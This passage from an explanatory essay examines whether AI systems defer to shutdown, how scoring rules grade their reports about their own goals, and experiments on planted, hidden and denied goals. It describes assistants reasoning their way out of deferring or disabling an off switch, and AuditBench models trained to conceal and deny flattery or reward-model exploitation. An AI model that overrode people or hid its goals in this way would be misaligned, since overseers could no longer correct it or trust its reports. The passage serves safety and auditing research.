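The faulty system is uncertain about θ but certain of the formula that contains θ, so no instruction can teach it that the formula is wrong. Designers could make it uncertain about the formula too, but it would then rely on some further assumption about which formulas are possible. Carey argues that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter to be safe in this way, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

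*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further problems. One is that a system may not value learning. By Good's theorem, free information never hurts an agent on average if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent may refuse free information if it pays special attention to the worst case, in which the information misleads it, or if it thinks it could update incorrectly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic system would have reason to think it could update incorrectly.

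Neth's other problem is misleading signals. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer always matches her preference, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves nine times out of ten, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. But if her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

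*0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε*.

This falls below 40 when ε is more than about 1.2 per cent. Alice might mishear the question, lie or deceive herself, so an error rate of 2 per cent is plausible.

The assistant in this example still satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem. Neth explains that deferring differs from learning because an assistant that defers has to do what Alice says. If it could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would never do worse than booking at once. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, it would book whatever she said.

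Neth accepts that the assistant is right not to defer if its initial credences are reasonable, since a "no" from Alice is fairly likely to be a mistake. But the game was meant to keep people safe even if the designers couldn't specify human preferences correctly, and it may be just as hard to specify the right initial credences about those preferences. A confident system that reasoned as the assistant does could carry out a climate plan without asking anyone, even if the plan permanently turned the sky orange.

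The 1.2 per cent threshold is specific to this example, where asking was worth only 0.5 more than booking to begin with. In the earlier example, with a credence of 0.6, deferring was still better at error rates of up to 40 per cent. Neth's argument therefore weakens the case for deferring most when the system is already confident, and leaves that case fairly strong when the system is very unsure.

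Doubt about what humans want may also fail to stop a robot from disabling its off switch if the robot can resolve that doubt another way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to, and only then decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when the human and the machine have different information, letting them exchange a limited amount of it can make the machine defer less, even though it never lowers the payoff they expect to share.

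*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers a reason to obey that doesn't depend on doubt. It argues, against the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent to whether they dodge people's orders. Such an agent could be certain of its goal and still accept shutdown, because dodging the order would be bad by its own standards. This could help with Neth's confident assistant, which would then have a reason not to overrule Alice. It doesn't answer Carey, since a programming error could affect how much the system cares about orders as easily as anything else. The paper acknowledges that its argument would be weaker for agents that were badly confused about human preferences or cared little about them, but says that anyone who assumes agents will be like this has to argue for it.

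### No doubt, or no way to express it

A system that is certain of its goals also can't honestly report different degrees of confidence in them. Suppose an assistant is certain both that it prefers accuracy to approval and that the gap between them is more than 0.5 on the earlier scale. It has to report 100 per cent for both, even if thousands of past choices support the first claim and only a handful support the second. Its reports then don't help researchers decide which claim to check. Some ways of scoring reports also penalise a false "100 per cent" without limit.

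But a system that always reports 100 per cent, or just answers "accuracy", isn't necessarily certain. The form it is filling in might allow only one-word answers, or training might have taught it to sound sure. It might also not know how sure it is. Jeffrey sees no reason why people must be aware of their own partial beliefs. His example of the recording also shows that a person can be 90 per cent sure they are hearing Gielgud without being able to say what in the voice convinced them. So an assistant that can't give reasons for being 80 per cent sure of its goal hasn't necessarily made that figure up.

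Researchers can use evidence to tell the two cases apart even if the assistant gives only one-word answers. Suppose the assistant names the goal it thinks more likely, and researchers show it, one at a time, records of itself agreeing with mistaken users. As before, each record favours approval by 4 to 1.

| Credence in accuracy at the start | Records needed before it answers "approval" |
|---|---|
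| 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 4 |
| 0.9999 | 7 |
| 1 | it never does |

The number of records gives a rough measure of a credence that the assistant can't state. No finite number of records could prove that its credence was exactly 1, but after about twenty, the difference between 1 and something very close to 1 would hardly matter.

An answer can also change for the wrong reason. Shapira and colleagues found that models give too much weight to claims in the conversation, so an assistant might switch its answer to "approval" just because of repeated suggestions in the records. Researchers could check for this by telling the assistant that the same records came from an unrelated model. If it still changed its answer about itself, it wouldn't be treating the records as evidence about its own goal.

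An answer that never changes is harder to interpret, because training might have taught the assistant to name its official goal whatever it believes. Researchers could then look for doubt in its behavior, for example by testing whether it would accept a small loss to check its own records. Accepting the loss would be a sign of doubt. Declining wouldn't show certainty, however, if the assistant followed the self-confident rule that Isaacs and Levinstein propose. That rule evaluates options as if the agent already knew its own preferences, so even an assistant with serious doubts about its goal would accept no loss to resolve them.

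## How do scoring rules grade a report about goals?

A score compares a report with a fact, and nobody can look up whether an assistant's goal is accuracy. But if its goal is whichever goal best predicts its choices, then researchers can check the report "my goal is accuracy" against what the assistant chooses.

### Turning a goal into a checkable statement

Researchers could write 100 conversations in which a user is wrong and would rather not hear it. They would ask the assistant, without showing it the conversations, how likely it is to give the accurate answer in more than 50 of them. Then they would run the conversations and count the accurate answers. The conversations should cover many kinds of situations, from arithmetic to comments on a user's poem. The researchers should also decide what counts as accurate before they see any answers.

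An assistant might agree with a mistaken user because it doesn't know the right answer either, not to flatter them. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should train language models for consistency, describes a common way to measure sycophancy. Researchers ask the same question twice, change only the view the user expresses, and see how far the answer moves towards that view. To avoid counting ignorance as flattery, they could leave out any conversation in which the assistant gets the answer wrong even when the user expresses no view.

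The right probability depends on the wording of the statement. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.8 that it aims at accuracy. As before, it thinks that a system aiming at accuracy corrects mistaken users in eight out of ten conversations, and a system aiming at approval in two out of ten. It should then give "I will correct this user" a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But it should give "I will correct the user in more than 50 of 100 independent conversations" a probability of about 0.8, the same as its credence that it aims at accuracy, because a system aiming at accuracy would almost certainly do this and a system aiming at approval almost certainly wouldn't.

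Neither figure measures how strong the preference is. An assistant that only slightly prefers accuracy might still act on that preference in all 100 conversations.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Weather forecasters faced a similar problem long before anyone asked a machine about its goals. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems often led forecasters to predict something other than what they thought would happen. He proposed a score that would give them no reason to do this. For a single statement, the Brier score is

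*(p − y)²*,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it gives exactly twice this number.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. Lower is better for both scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite convention, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the newer literature treats lower as better.

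A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by stating anything other than their actual credence. It is strictly proper if they expect to do worse whenever they state anything else. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose that the assistant has a credence of q in a statement and gives it a probability of p. It expects a score of

*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*.

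The last term depends only on the assistant's credence, so the choice of p doesn't affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the assistant expects the best score when it states its credence.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which falls as p rises to q and then increases.

The table shows the average scores for statements that are true 80 per cent of the time.

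| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.20 | infinite |

If the statement is true four times out of five, a report of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 when it is true and 0.64 when it is false, for an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A report of 1 receives no penalty when the statement is true and a penalty of 1 when it is false, for an average of 0.20.

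Squaring the gap between p and y matters because the plain gap isn't a proper score. With the same statements, an assistant that was 80 per cent sure would receive an average penalty of 0.32 for saying 0.8 but only 0.20 for saying 1, so it would do best to claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the closely related linear score, which rewards forecasters with the probability they gave to what happened.

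### Should a false "100 per cent" cost infinitely much?

The Brier score penalizes unjustified certainty very little. If a statement is true 99 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.0099 for reporting 0.99 and 0.0100 for reporting 1, so an assistant has almost no incentive to admit the remaining doubt. But an assistant that is certain of its goal can't learn that it is wrong, while one at 0.99 can. The logarithmic score penalizes certainty far more heavily, with an average penalty of 0.056 for reporting 0.99 and an infinite one for reporting 1.

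An infinite penalty makes some sense, because "100 per cent" means there is no chance of being wrong, and a single counterexample refutes that. But it can make averages useless. If an assistant says "100 per cent" about 1,000 statements and is wrong about one, its average penalty is infinite, while an assistant that gives no information by always saying "50 per cent" averages 0.69. The single error might even be the researchers' fault, if they marked an accurate answer as flattery. Or the assistant might have been 99.7 per cent sure and had to round to a whole number.

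In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to state how likely its answers were to be right. One of their rewards is a capped logarithmic score, which treats any probability above 1 − ε as 1 − ε and any below ε as ε. If ε is 0.01, a false "100 per cent" receives a penalty of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. The assistant that was wrong once in 1,000 statements would then have an average penalty of about 0.015, far lower than that of the assistant that always says "50 per cent". But the capped score gives an assistant no reason to distinguish 99.5 per cent from 100.

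The better score depends on what people will do with the reports. Suppose a hospital will use an assistant only if the assistant gives a probability of at least t that it aims at accuracy. Gneiting and Raftery explain, following the statistician Mark Schervish, that a proper score for yes-or-no statements amounts to a weighted average over decisions like this one, with different thresholds t. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic score gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 gets about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5. A hospital that insists on 99 per cent has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, with a cap set well above 99 per cent so that one marking error doesn't determine the result.

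### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose an assistant states before each of 100 conversations how likely it is to answer accurately, and it answers accurately in 80 of them. If it always says "80 per cent", it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which conversations to watch. Brier made the same point about weather forecasts. Even if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, we also need to know how often the forecaster uses each probability, and forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful.

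Suppose also that 80 of the conversations are about facts and 20 about the user's own writing. The assistant gives the accurate answer in 72 of the conversations about facts but in only 8 of those about writing. The table compares three assistants that all behave this way but report on themselves differently.

| Stated probability for facts | Stated probability for writing | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
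|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.146 |

The columns come from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a simpler way:

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often statements given that probability are true. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated assistant scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of true statements. For the assistant that says 0.9 and 0.4, resolution is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three assistants.

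The assistant that says 1 and 0.1 is badly calibrated, but it has a better Brier score than the one that always says 0.8. Once researchers learn that its "1" means 0.9 and its "0.1" means 0.4, they can also correct its future reports and expect a Brier score of 0.12. No such correction would improve the reports of the assistant that always says 0.8. That assistant does have the better logarithmic score, because the other one was certain of eight statements that were false.

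Murphy's formula needs many statements for each stated probability. If an assistant gives 100 statements 100 different probabilities, each probability has an observed frequency of either 0 or 1, so the assistant's resolution looks as good as possible even if it is guessing. Researchers usually group similar probabilities to avoid this, though Siegert points out that the formula's three parts may then no longer add up to the Brier score.

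### Comparing the assistant with an outside observer

Good resolution doesn't show that the assistant has any special access to itself. Anyone who read its past conversations could notice that it is less accurate about users' writing. To test for introspection, researchers can give an outside observer the same records and ask it to forecast the same choices. The observer could be a person, a statistical model or another language model. A skill score then compares the two:

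*skill = 1 − (assistant's Brier score / observer's Brier score)*.

A perfect assistant has skill 1, an assistant no better than the observer has skill 0, and a worse one has negative skill. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19, while giving rain a 30 per cent chance every time would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's skill was therefore about 0.55.

Skill depends heavily on which observer the assistant is compared with. The assistant that says 0.9 and 0.4 has a skill of 0.25 against an observer who knows only that it is accurate 80 per cent of the time. Its skill is 0 against an observer who has noticed that its accuracy differs between facts and writing. Siegert warns that the long-run average is often a poor comparison for a forecast. In his example, forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 improve on the long-run average by more than a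 third, but they improve on a simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature by less than a quarter. If a test of introspection used a weak observer, we could mistake ordinary pattern-spotting for self-knowledge.

Even an assistant that beats a strong observer might just be better at forecasting. Researchers could check this by having both forecast the choices of an unrelated system. The assistant might also rehearse, which means answering the question privately and then reporting the answer. The observer can't do that, so rehearsal is a kind of introspection, but it doesn't require knowing the goal behind the answer. Rehearsal is harder if the statement is about the majority of 100 conversations the assistant hasn't seen.

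An assistant could also have some inner access and still score worse than the observer because its probabilities are too extreme. The assistant that reports probabilities of 1 and 0.1 has a skill of about −0.22 against an observer who scores 0.12, although its resolution is as good as that observer's. Researchers should therefore also compare the two after correcting both sets of probabilities.

Skill scores are useful for interpreting results but can be bad as rewards. Gneiting and Raftery point out that they are generally improper, even if the underlying score is proper. Suppose the observer gives a statement a probability of 0.9 and the assistant's credence is 0.8. The observer's Brier score will be 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If the assistant states p, it expects its skill to fall short of 1 by

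*0.8 × (1 − p)² / 0.01 + 0.2 × p² / 0.81*,

which is smallest when p is about 0.997. Dividing by the observer's score makes small errors very expensive when the observer is nearly right, so an assistant that is 80 per cent sure does best to claim near certainty. Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. Subtracting the observer's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem entirely, because nothing the assistant says can change how well the observer did.

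### A perfect score without belief

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the assistant chooses the report with the best expected score, calculated from its own credences. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a self-confident agent that instead uses its credences conditional on D, the proposition that its credences, utilities and options are what they actually are.

Let G be "I prefer accuracy to approval", understood as a claim about the agent's utilities. If G is true, D implies it, so P(G | D) = 1 even if the agent's credence in G is low. For an agent that wants a good Brier score, stating p then has an expected cost of

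*P(G | D) × (1 − p)² + (1 − P(G | D)) × p² = (1 − p)²*,

which is lowest when p is 1. If the agent in fact prefers approval, D implies that G is false. The expected cost is then p², so the agent says 0. The logarithmic score leads to the same reports. The derivation requires only that the agent give its actual situation some positive probability.

Suppose the agent prefers accuracy but has a credence of only 0.1 that it does. An ordinary agent would report 0.1 and receive a penalty of 0.81, while the self-confident agent reports 1 and receives a penalty of 0. It reports 1 for the same reason that it would bet on its actual preferences at any odds.

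The score still correctly measures how accurate the agent's report is, but researchers can no longer use it to tell what the agent believes. To them, the agent would look like one that had perfect introspection and was certain of its preferences. Isaacs and Levinstein's agent still reports its actual credences in propositions that are independent of its decision situation, so if it is 70 per cent sure of rain, it says 70 per cent. A good record on such questions therefore wouldn't show that its reports about itself also express its credences.

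Forecasts of an agent's own behaviour lie in between. Suppose an ordinary agent prefers accuracy and has a credence of 0.8 that it does. It gives "I will correct this user" a probability of 0.68. The self-confident agent with the same preference gives 0.8, the rate it expects of a system that prefers accuracy. For "I will correct the user in more than 50 of 100 conversations", the ordinary agent gives about 0.8 and the self-confident agent gives almost 1.

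Researchers could instead ask the agent about its credence. Credences are part of the agent's decision situation, so if the researchers scored the statement "my credence that I prefer accuracy is 0.1", the agent would give it a probability of 1 too. The agent would then say it is certain that it prefers accuracy and also certain that its credence in this is only 0.1. But to score the second answer, the researchers would already have to know the agent's credence.

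### Other ways of answering

The simplest report is a yes-or-no answer, which researchers can grade as right or wrong. Gneiting and Raftery classify this scoring rule as proper but not strictly proper. If asked whether it aims at accuracy, an assistant that is 51 per cent sure it does and one that is 99 per cent sure both do best by answering "yes", so the score can't distinguish them.

A scoring rule that allows "I don't know" can help reveal how sure an assistant is. Wu and colleagues describe a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An assistant that is 80 per cent sure expects to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should decline, while one that is 95 per cent sure expects to score 0.5 and should answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the assistant's confidence is at least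 t, so researchers could narrow down that confidence by repeating the question with different values of t.

This worked less well in practice. When Wu and colleagues trained their model with such thresholds on maths problems, the threshold hardly affected how often it declined to answer, and it declined too often when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state a probability and rewarded it with proper scores. After training on maths, the model was about as well calibrated on factual questions as much larger models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly. These questions all had answer keys, so the result suggests that training can teach a model to state useful probabilities, but not that it can do so for goals.

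Probabilities also let researchers remove some of the luck from the score. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so even an assistant that accurately reports an 80 per cent chance of correcting users will average a Brier score of 0.16. Pres and colleagues describe asking a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, sampling many answers, and comparing the stated probability with the share that were right. Researchers could do the same with corrections. If the assistant gives a probability of 0.8 and corrects the user in 80 of 100 samples, the squared gap between the probability and the share is 0.

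Some assistants might be unable to put a number on how likely they are to flatter, but could still rank conversations by how likely they are to be accurate. Researchers would take every pair of conversations in which the assistant was accurate in one and flattering in the other, and count how often it had ranked the accurate one higher, with a tie counting as half. In the example with facts and writing, the assistant that says 0.9 and 0.4 and the overconfident one that says 1 and 0.1 both get 75 per cent, while always saying 0.8 gets 50 per cent. Overconfidence therefore doesn't affect this score. A ranking also doesn't show how often an assistant flatters overall. An assistant that flatters 60 per cent of the time about facts and 90 per cent about writing could rank the two correctly without revealing that it usually flatters.

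Free text can contain much more, such as "I correct factual mistakes but tend to soften criticism of people's work", but somebody has to judge whether it fits the assistant's behaviour. Pres and colleagues suggest that language models can do this on a large scale, since checking whether two responses are consistent is easier than producing consistent ones. However, judging only whether a description fits tends to reward vague ones such as "I try to be helpful and honest", which is compatible with almost any set of choices.

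In a stricter method, the judge uses the description to forecast the assistant's choices without seeing them. Researchers then compare the Brier score of these forecasts with the judge's score without the description. If the description says that the assistant softens criticism of people's work, the judge can lower its probabilities for the conversations about writing, and its score should improve if the description is true. A description such as "I try to be helpful and honest" would leave the score about the same, or worsen it if the judge took it to mean that the assistant never flatters. The result still depends on the judge, who may misread a good description or already know enough about the assistant not to need one.

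## Do language models report the goals they were trained to have?

Researchers can make a model's report about its goal easier to check by training the goal into the model themselves. This is called a planted goal. They choose a preference, train the model on many examples of choices that follow it, and then ask the model in a new conversation what it prefers. The training examples must never describe the preference, because the model could then repeat the description. For example, researchers could plant a preference for accuracy by training an assistant on thousands of conversations in which it corrects mistaken users, as long as nobody in them says that the assistant cares about accuracy.

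Language models can sometimes report planted preferences quite accurately, but they may act on a preference well before they can report it. In the newest experiment, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model's stated preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices early in training, and of 0.83 later. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

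### Choosing for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) introduced the design of this experiment in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a secret weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. If x₁ to x₅ are the attributes of an option, rescaled to be comparable, the option's score is

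*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅*,

and the character picks the option with the higher score. The researchers drew the weights at random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated which weights best explained them. In separate conversations, they told the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't been trained on the characters' choices, the same question, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the match.

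Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares the largest Qwen3 model, saved at two points in training, with the OpenAI models.

| Model | Correlation of choices with planted weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, earlier copy | 0.82 | 0.25 |
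| Qwen3-32B, later copy | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The earlier Qwen3 copy had learned most of what it needed to choose for Macbeth, but it described his preferences badly. The later copy described them well, though nobody had trained either copy to do so. The reports improved much later than the choices, which supports the earlier doubt that a network's stated goal would switch at the same training update as its actual goal.

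All the Qwen3 models eventually made choices that fitted the planted weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report those weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so these models tended to claim the opposite of what they chose. Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The lag may depend on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters also learned to report accurately, but without the same lag. When the large Qwen3 model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though the researchers tried this on only one training run.

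A high correlation also doesn't show that a model reports the strength of its preferences accurately. If Macbeth's weights are 100, 50, 0, −50 and −100, a model that reports 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 gets a perfect correlation of 1, although it makes every preference look five times weaker. Neither experiment asked the models how sure they were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the reports. Researchers could fix this by asking, for example, how likely it is that ceiling height matters more to Macbeth than floor area, and grading the answer against his choices.

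### Reports about the model's own tendencies

Macbeth's preferences are not the assistant's, so the assistant may learn to describe them without learning anything about its own. Similarly, someone who helps a friend look for a flat may learn to describe the friend's taste without learning anything about their own.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, came closer to the question by training models to have broad tendencies. The training examples showed risky or cautious behaviour but never named the tendency. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could then say with significant accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, without any clues in the conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another of these models, trained on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

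Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such reports change when the behaviour does. Earlier research had shown that training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, they trained GPT-4.1 on data known to have this effect and then on data known to reverse it. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model or the versions given the second round of training did.

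The ratings followed the behaviour in both directions, which is encouraging, but a harmfulness rating is a much coarser report than five weights. The rating is also text that the model writes, and a model that has learned to write harmful things might write them about itself too. Its rating could then be accurate without any introspection.

### Does the model consult itself?

A model could give an accurate report by reading its own earlier answers and inferring what it wants. Its reports can also influence its behaviour, as earlier answers seemed to do in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues. Plunkett and colleagues avoided both problems by asking for choices and reports in separate conversations, as did Atkinson and colleagues.

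Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the reports as a side effect. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a simple case of this. Its researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to give randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions, then asked it what its first or second word was likely to be. The model learned to predict the words, even though its training contained no questions about itself. According to the paper, the model had come to associate each prompt with its trained answer, and gave the same answer when asked about the prompt.

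Something similar might happen with broad tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models sometimes kept this kind of self-knowledge even though the researchers had trained only a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a network's internal activity. Perhaps a vector that pushes a model towards the idea of risk makes it both choose gambles and call itself "risky" when asked to describe itself. The report would then be true and have the same cause as the choices, but the model wouldn't have examined anything.

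In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call the Macbeth experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and they accept that the models couldn't have worked out the weights from the question. But in their view, introspection in the strong sense also requires a model to represent its own processing. Training might instead have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model looks up when asked.

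Singh and colleagues also point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights, which is how the researchers got the values they used to score its reports. An outside observer using this method would easily outperform the model at estimating the weights. The experiments show that a model can report its preferences accurately, but not that it has information about them that an observer couldn't get from its choices.

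The source of a model's report about its goal could matter even to someone who only wants to know the goal, if that goal changes. Further training could alter the model's choices but leave a stored description of the goal unchanged, so a report based on that description would be out of date. A report that depends on whatever produces the choices should be more likely to change with them.

Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish accurate reports from grounded ones, which are caused by the process they describe. To look for grounding, they trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the Qwen3 model, each pair on the choices of one new character. In each pair, one add-on was applied to the earlier copy of the model and the other to the later copy. Both resulting models made choices that closely fitted the character's weights, but only the one built on the later copy reported those weights accurately.

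The researchers then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and ran the other task. The accurate reporters needed between a twelfth and an eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the add-on's effect.

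This is good evidence that choices and reports share more of their causes in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones. But every accurate reporter was built on the later copy and every inaccurate one on the earlier copy, so some other difference between the copies could explain part of the result. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the test can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be right for the wrong reasons.

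The researchers also suggest a possible reason the reports lagged behind. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the later copy of the Qwen3 model seemed to store the preferences five or six layers earlier than the first copy did. If a preference is stored in too late a layer, the parts of the network that put things into words may not be able to use it. To test this, they took a smaller, 40-layer Qwen3 model that hadn't learned to report accurately and trained it on the same choices, letting only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers change. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when later layers could change too.

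### Models trained to deny the goal

A model might be able to identify its planted goal and still deny having it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models for testing ways to uncover hidden behaviour. They made the models by giving copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours each. One behaviour is deferring to users even when they are wrong, much as an assistant that aims at approval would. Others include flattery, self-promotion and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

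When asked directly, the models often confessed to their behaviours. The researchers then trained them to keep quiet about these behaviours and tested them with 50 prompts the models hadn't seen. The models admitted the behaviours far less often but continued to show them, so a model can deny a goal that it has.

How much a denial should count depends on how often a model without the goal would also deny it. Suppose researchers think a model is equally likely to have or lack some goal. A model with the goal admits it in one answer out of five, and a model without it never claims to have it. A denial then lowers the researchers' credence that the model has the goal only from 50 to about 44 per cent. If training made a model with the goal deny it every time, the researchers would learn nothing from a denial.

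Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which breaks the rule that the training data should never describe the goal. The others learned from example conversations. The models trained on documents confessed more readily, even after they were trained to deny their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues take the confessions made before that training as a sign that the models are aware of their behaviours, but a model trained on a description may only be recalling it.

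In AuditBench's main test, another language model acts as an investigator. It questions the target model, makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the target continue pieces of text instead of answering as an assistant. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their hidden behaviours from documents and received the milder training to deny them. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and received the stronger training.

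These figures don't measure the accuracy of self-reports, since an investigator can discover just by talking to a model that it flatters people. The scoring also doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

Models that confess more are not necessarily more honest. With one tool, the researchers altered the models' internal activity to try to make them more honest. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

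AuditBench builds on a model that Marks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, the part of the training process that rates answers, and to conceal this. Its behavioural goal, in the four-sense scheme, was to score well on the training signal, whatever its designers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered this goal.

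Asking a model of this kind about itself reveals much less. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 general questions of a public replica with 52 planted behaviours, all serving the same goal. When the model had not been further trained to disclose these behaviours, its answers revealed only two of them.

### Training models to disclose

Training can also make reports more accurate. After Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation found for people reporting on their own choices is about 0.80. For characters whose preferences nobody had planted, the training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

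Shenoy and colleagues wanted a tool that would work on many models. They planted known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home, in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. Researchers can attach the adapter to a new model made from Llama 3.3 70B and ask that model what is unusual about it.

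With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next best method, but the current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its own best tool. The adapter may therefore have almost no advantage on this test, although small differences between versions of the benchmark make the comparison uncertain. The adapter does make the models describe their own behaviour much more often. With it, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description, and the replica of the reward-exploiting model described 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from two without it.

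In tests on a smaller model, a tiny adapter attached to one layer did 69 per cent as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that the adapter mostly draws out something the model has already learned. But even with the adapter, the replica never said that it was trying to score well with the reward model. Its training to conceal the goal may have been too strong, or it may have learned many habits without representing the goal that explains them.

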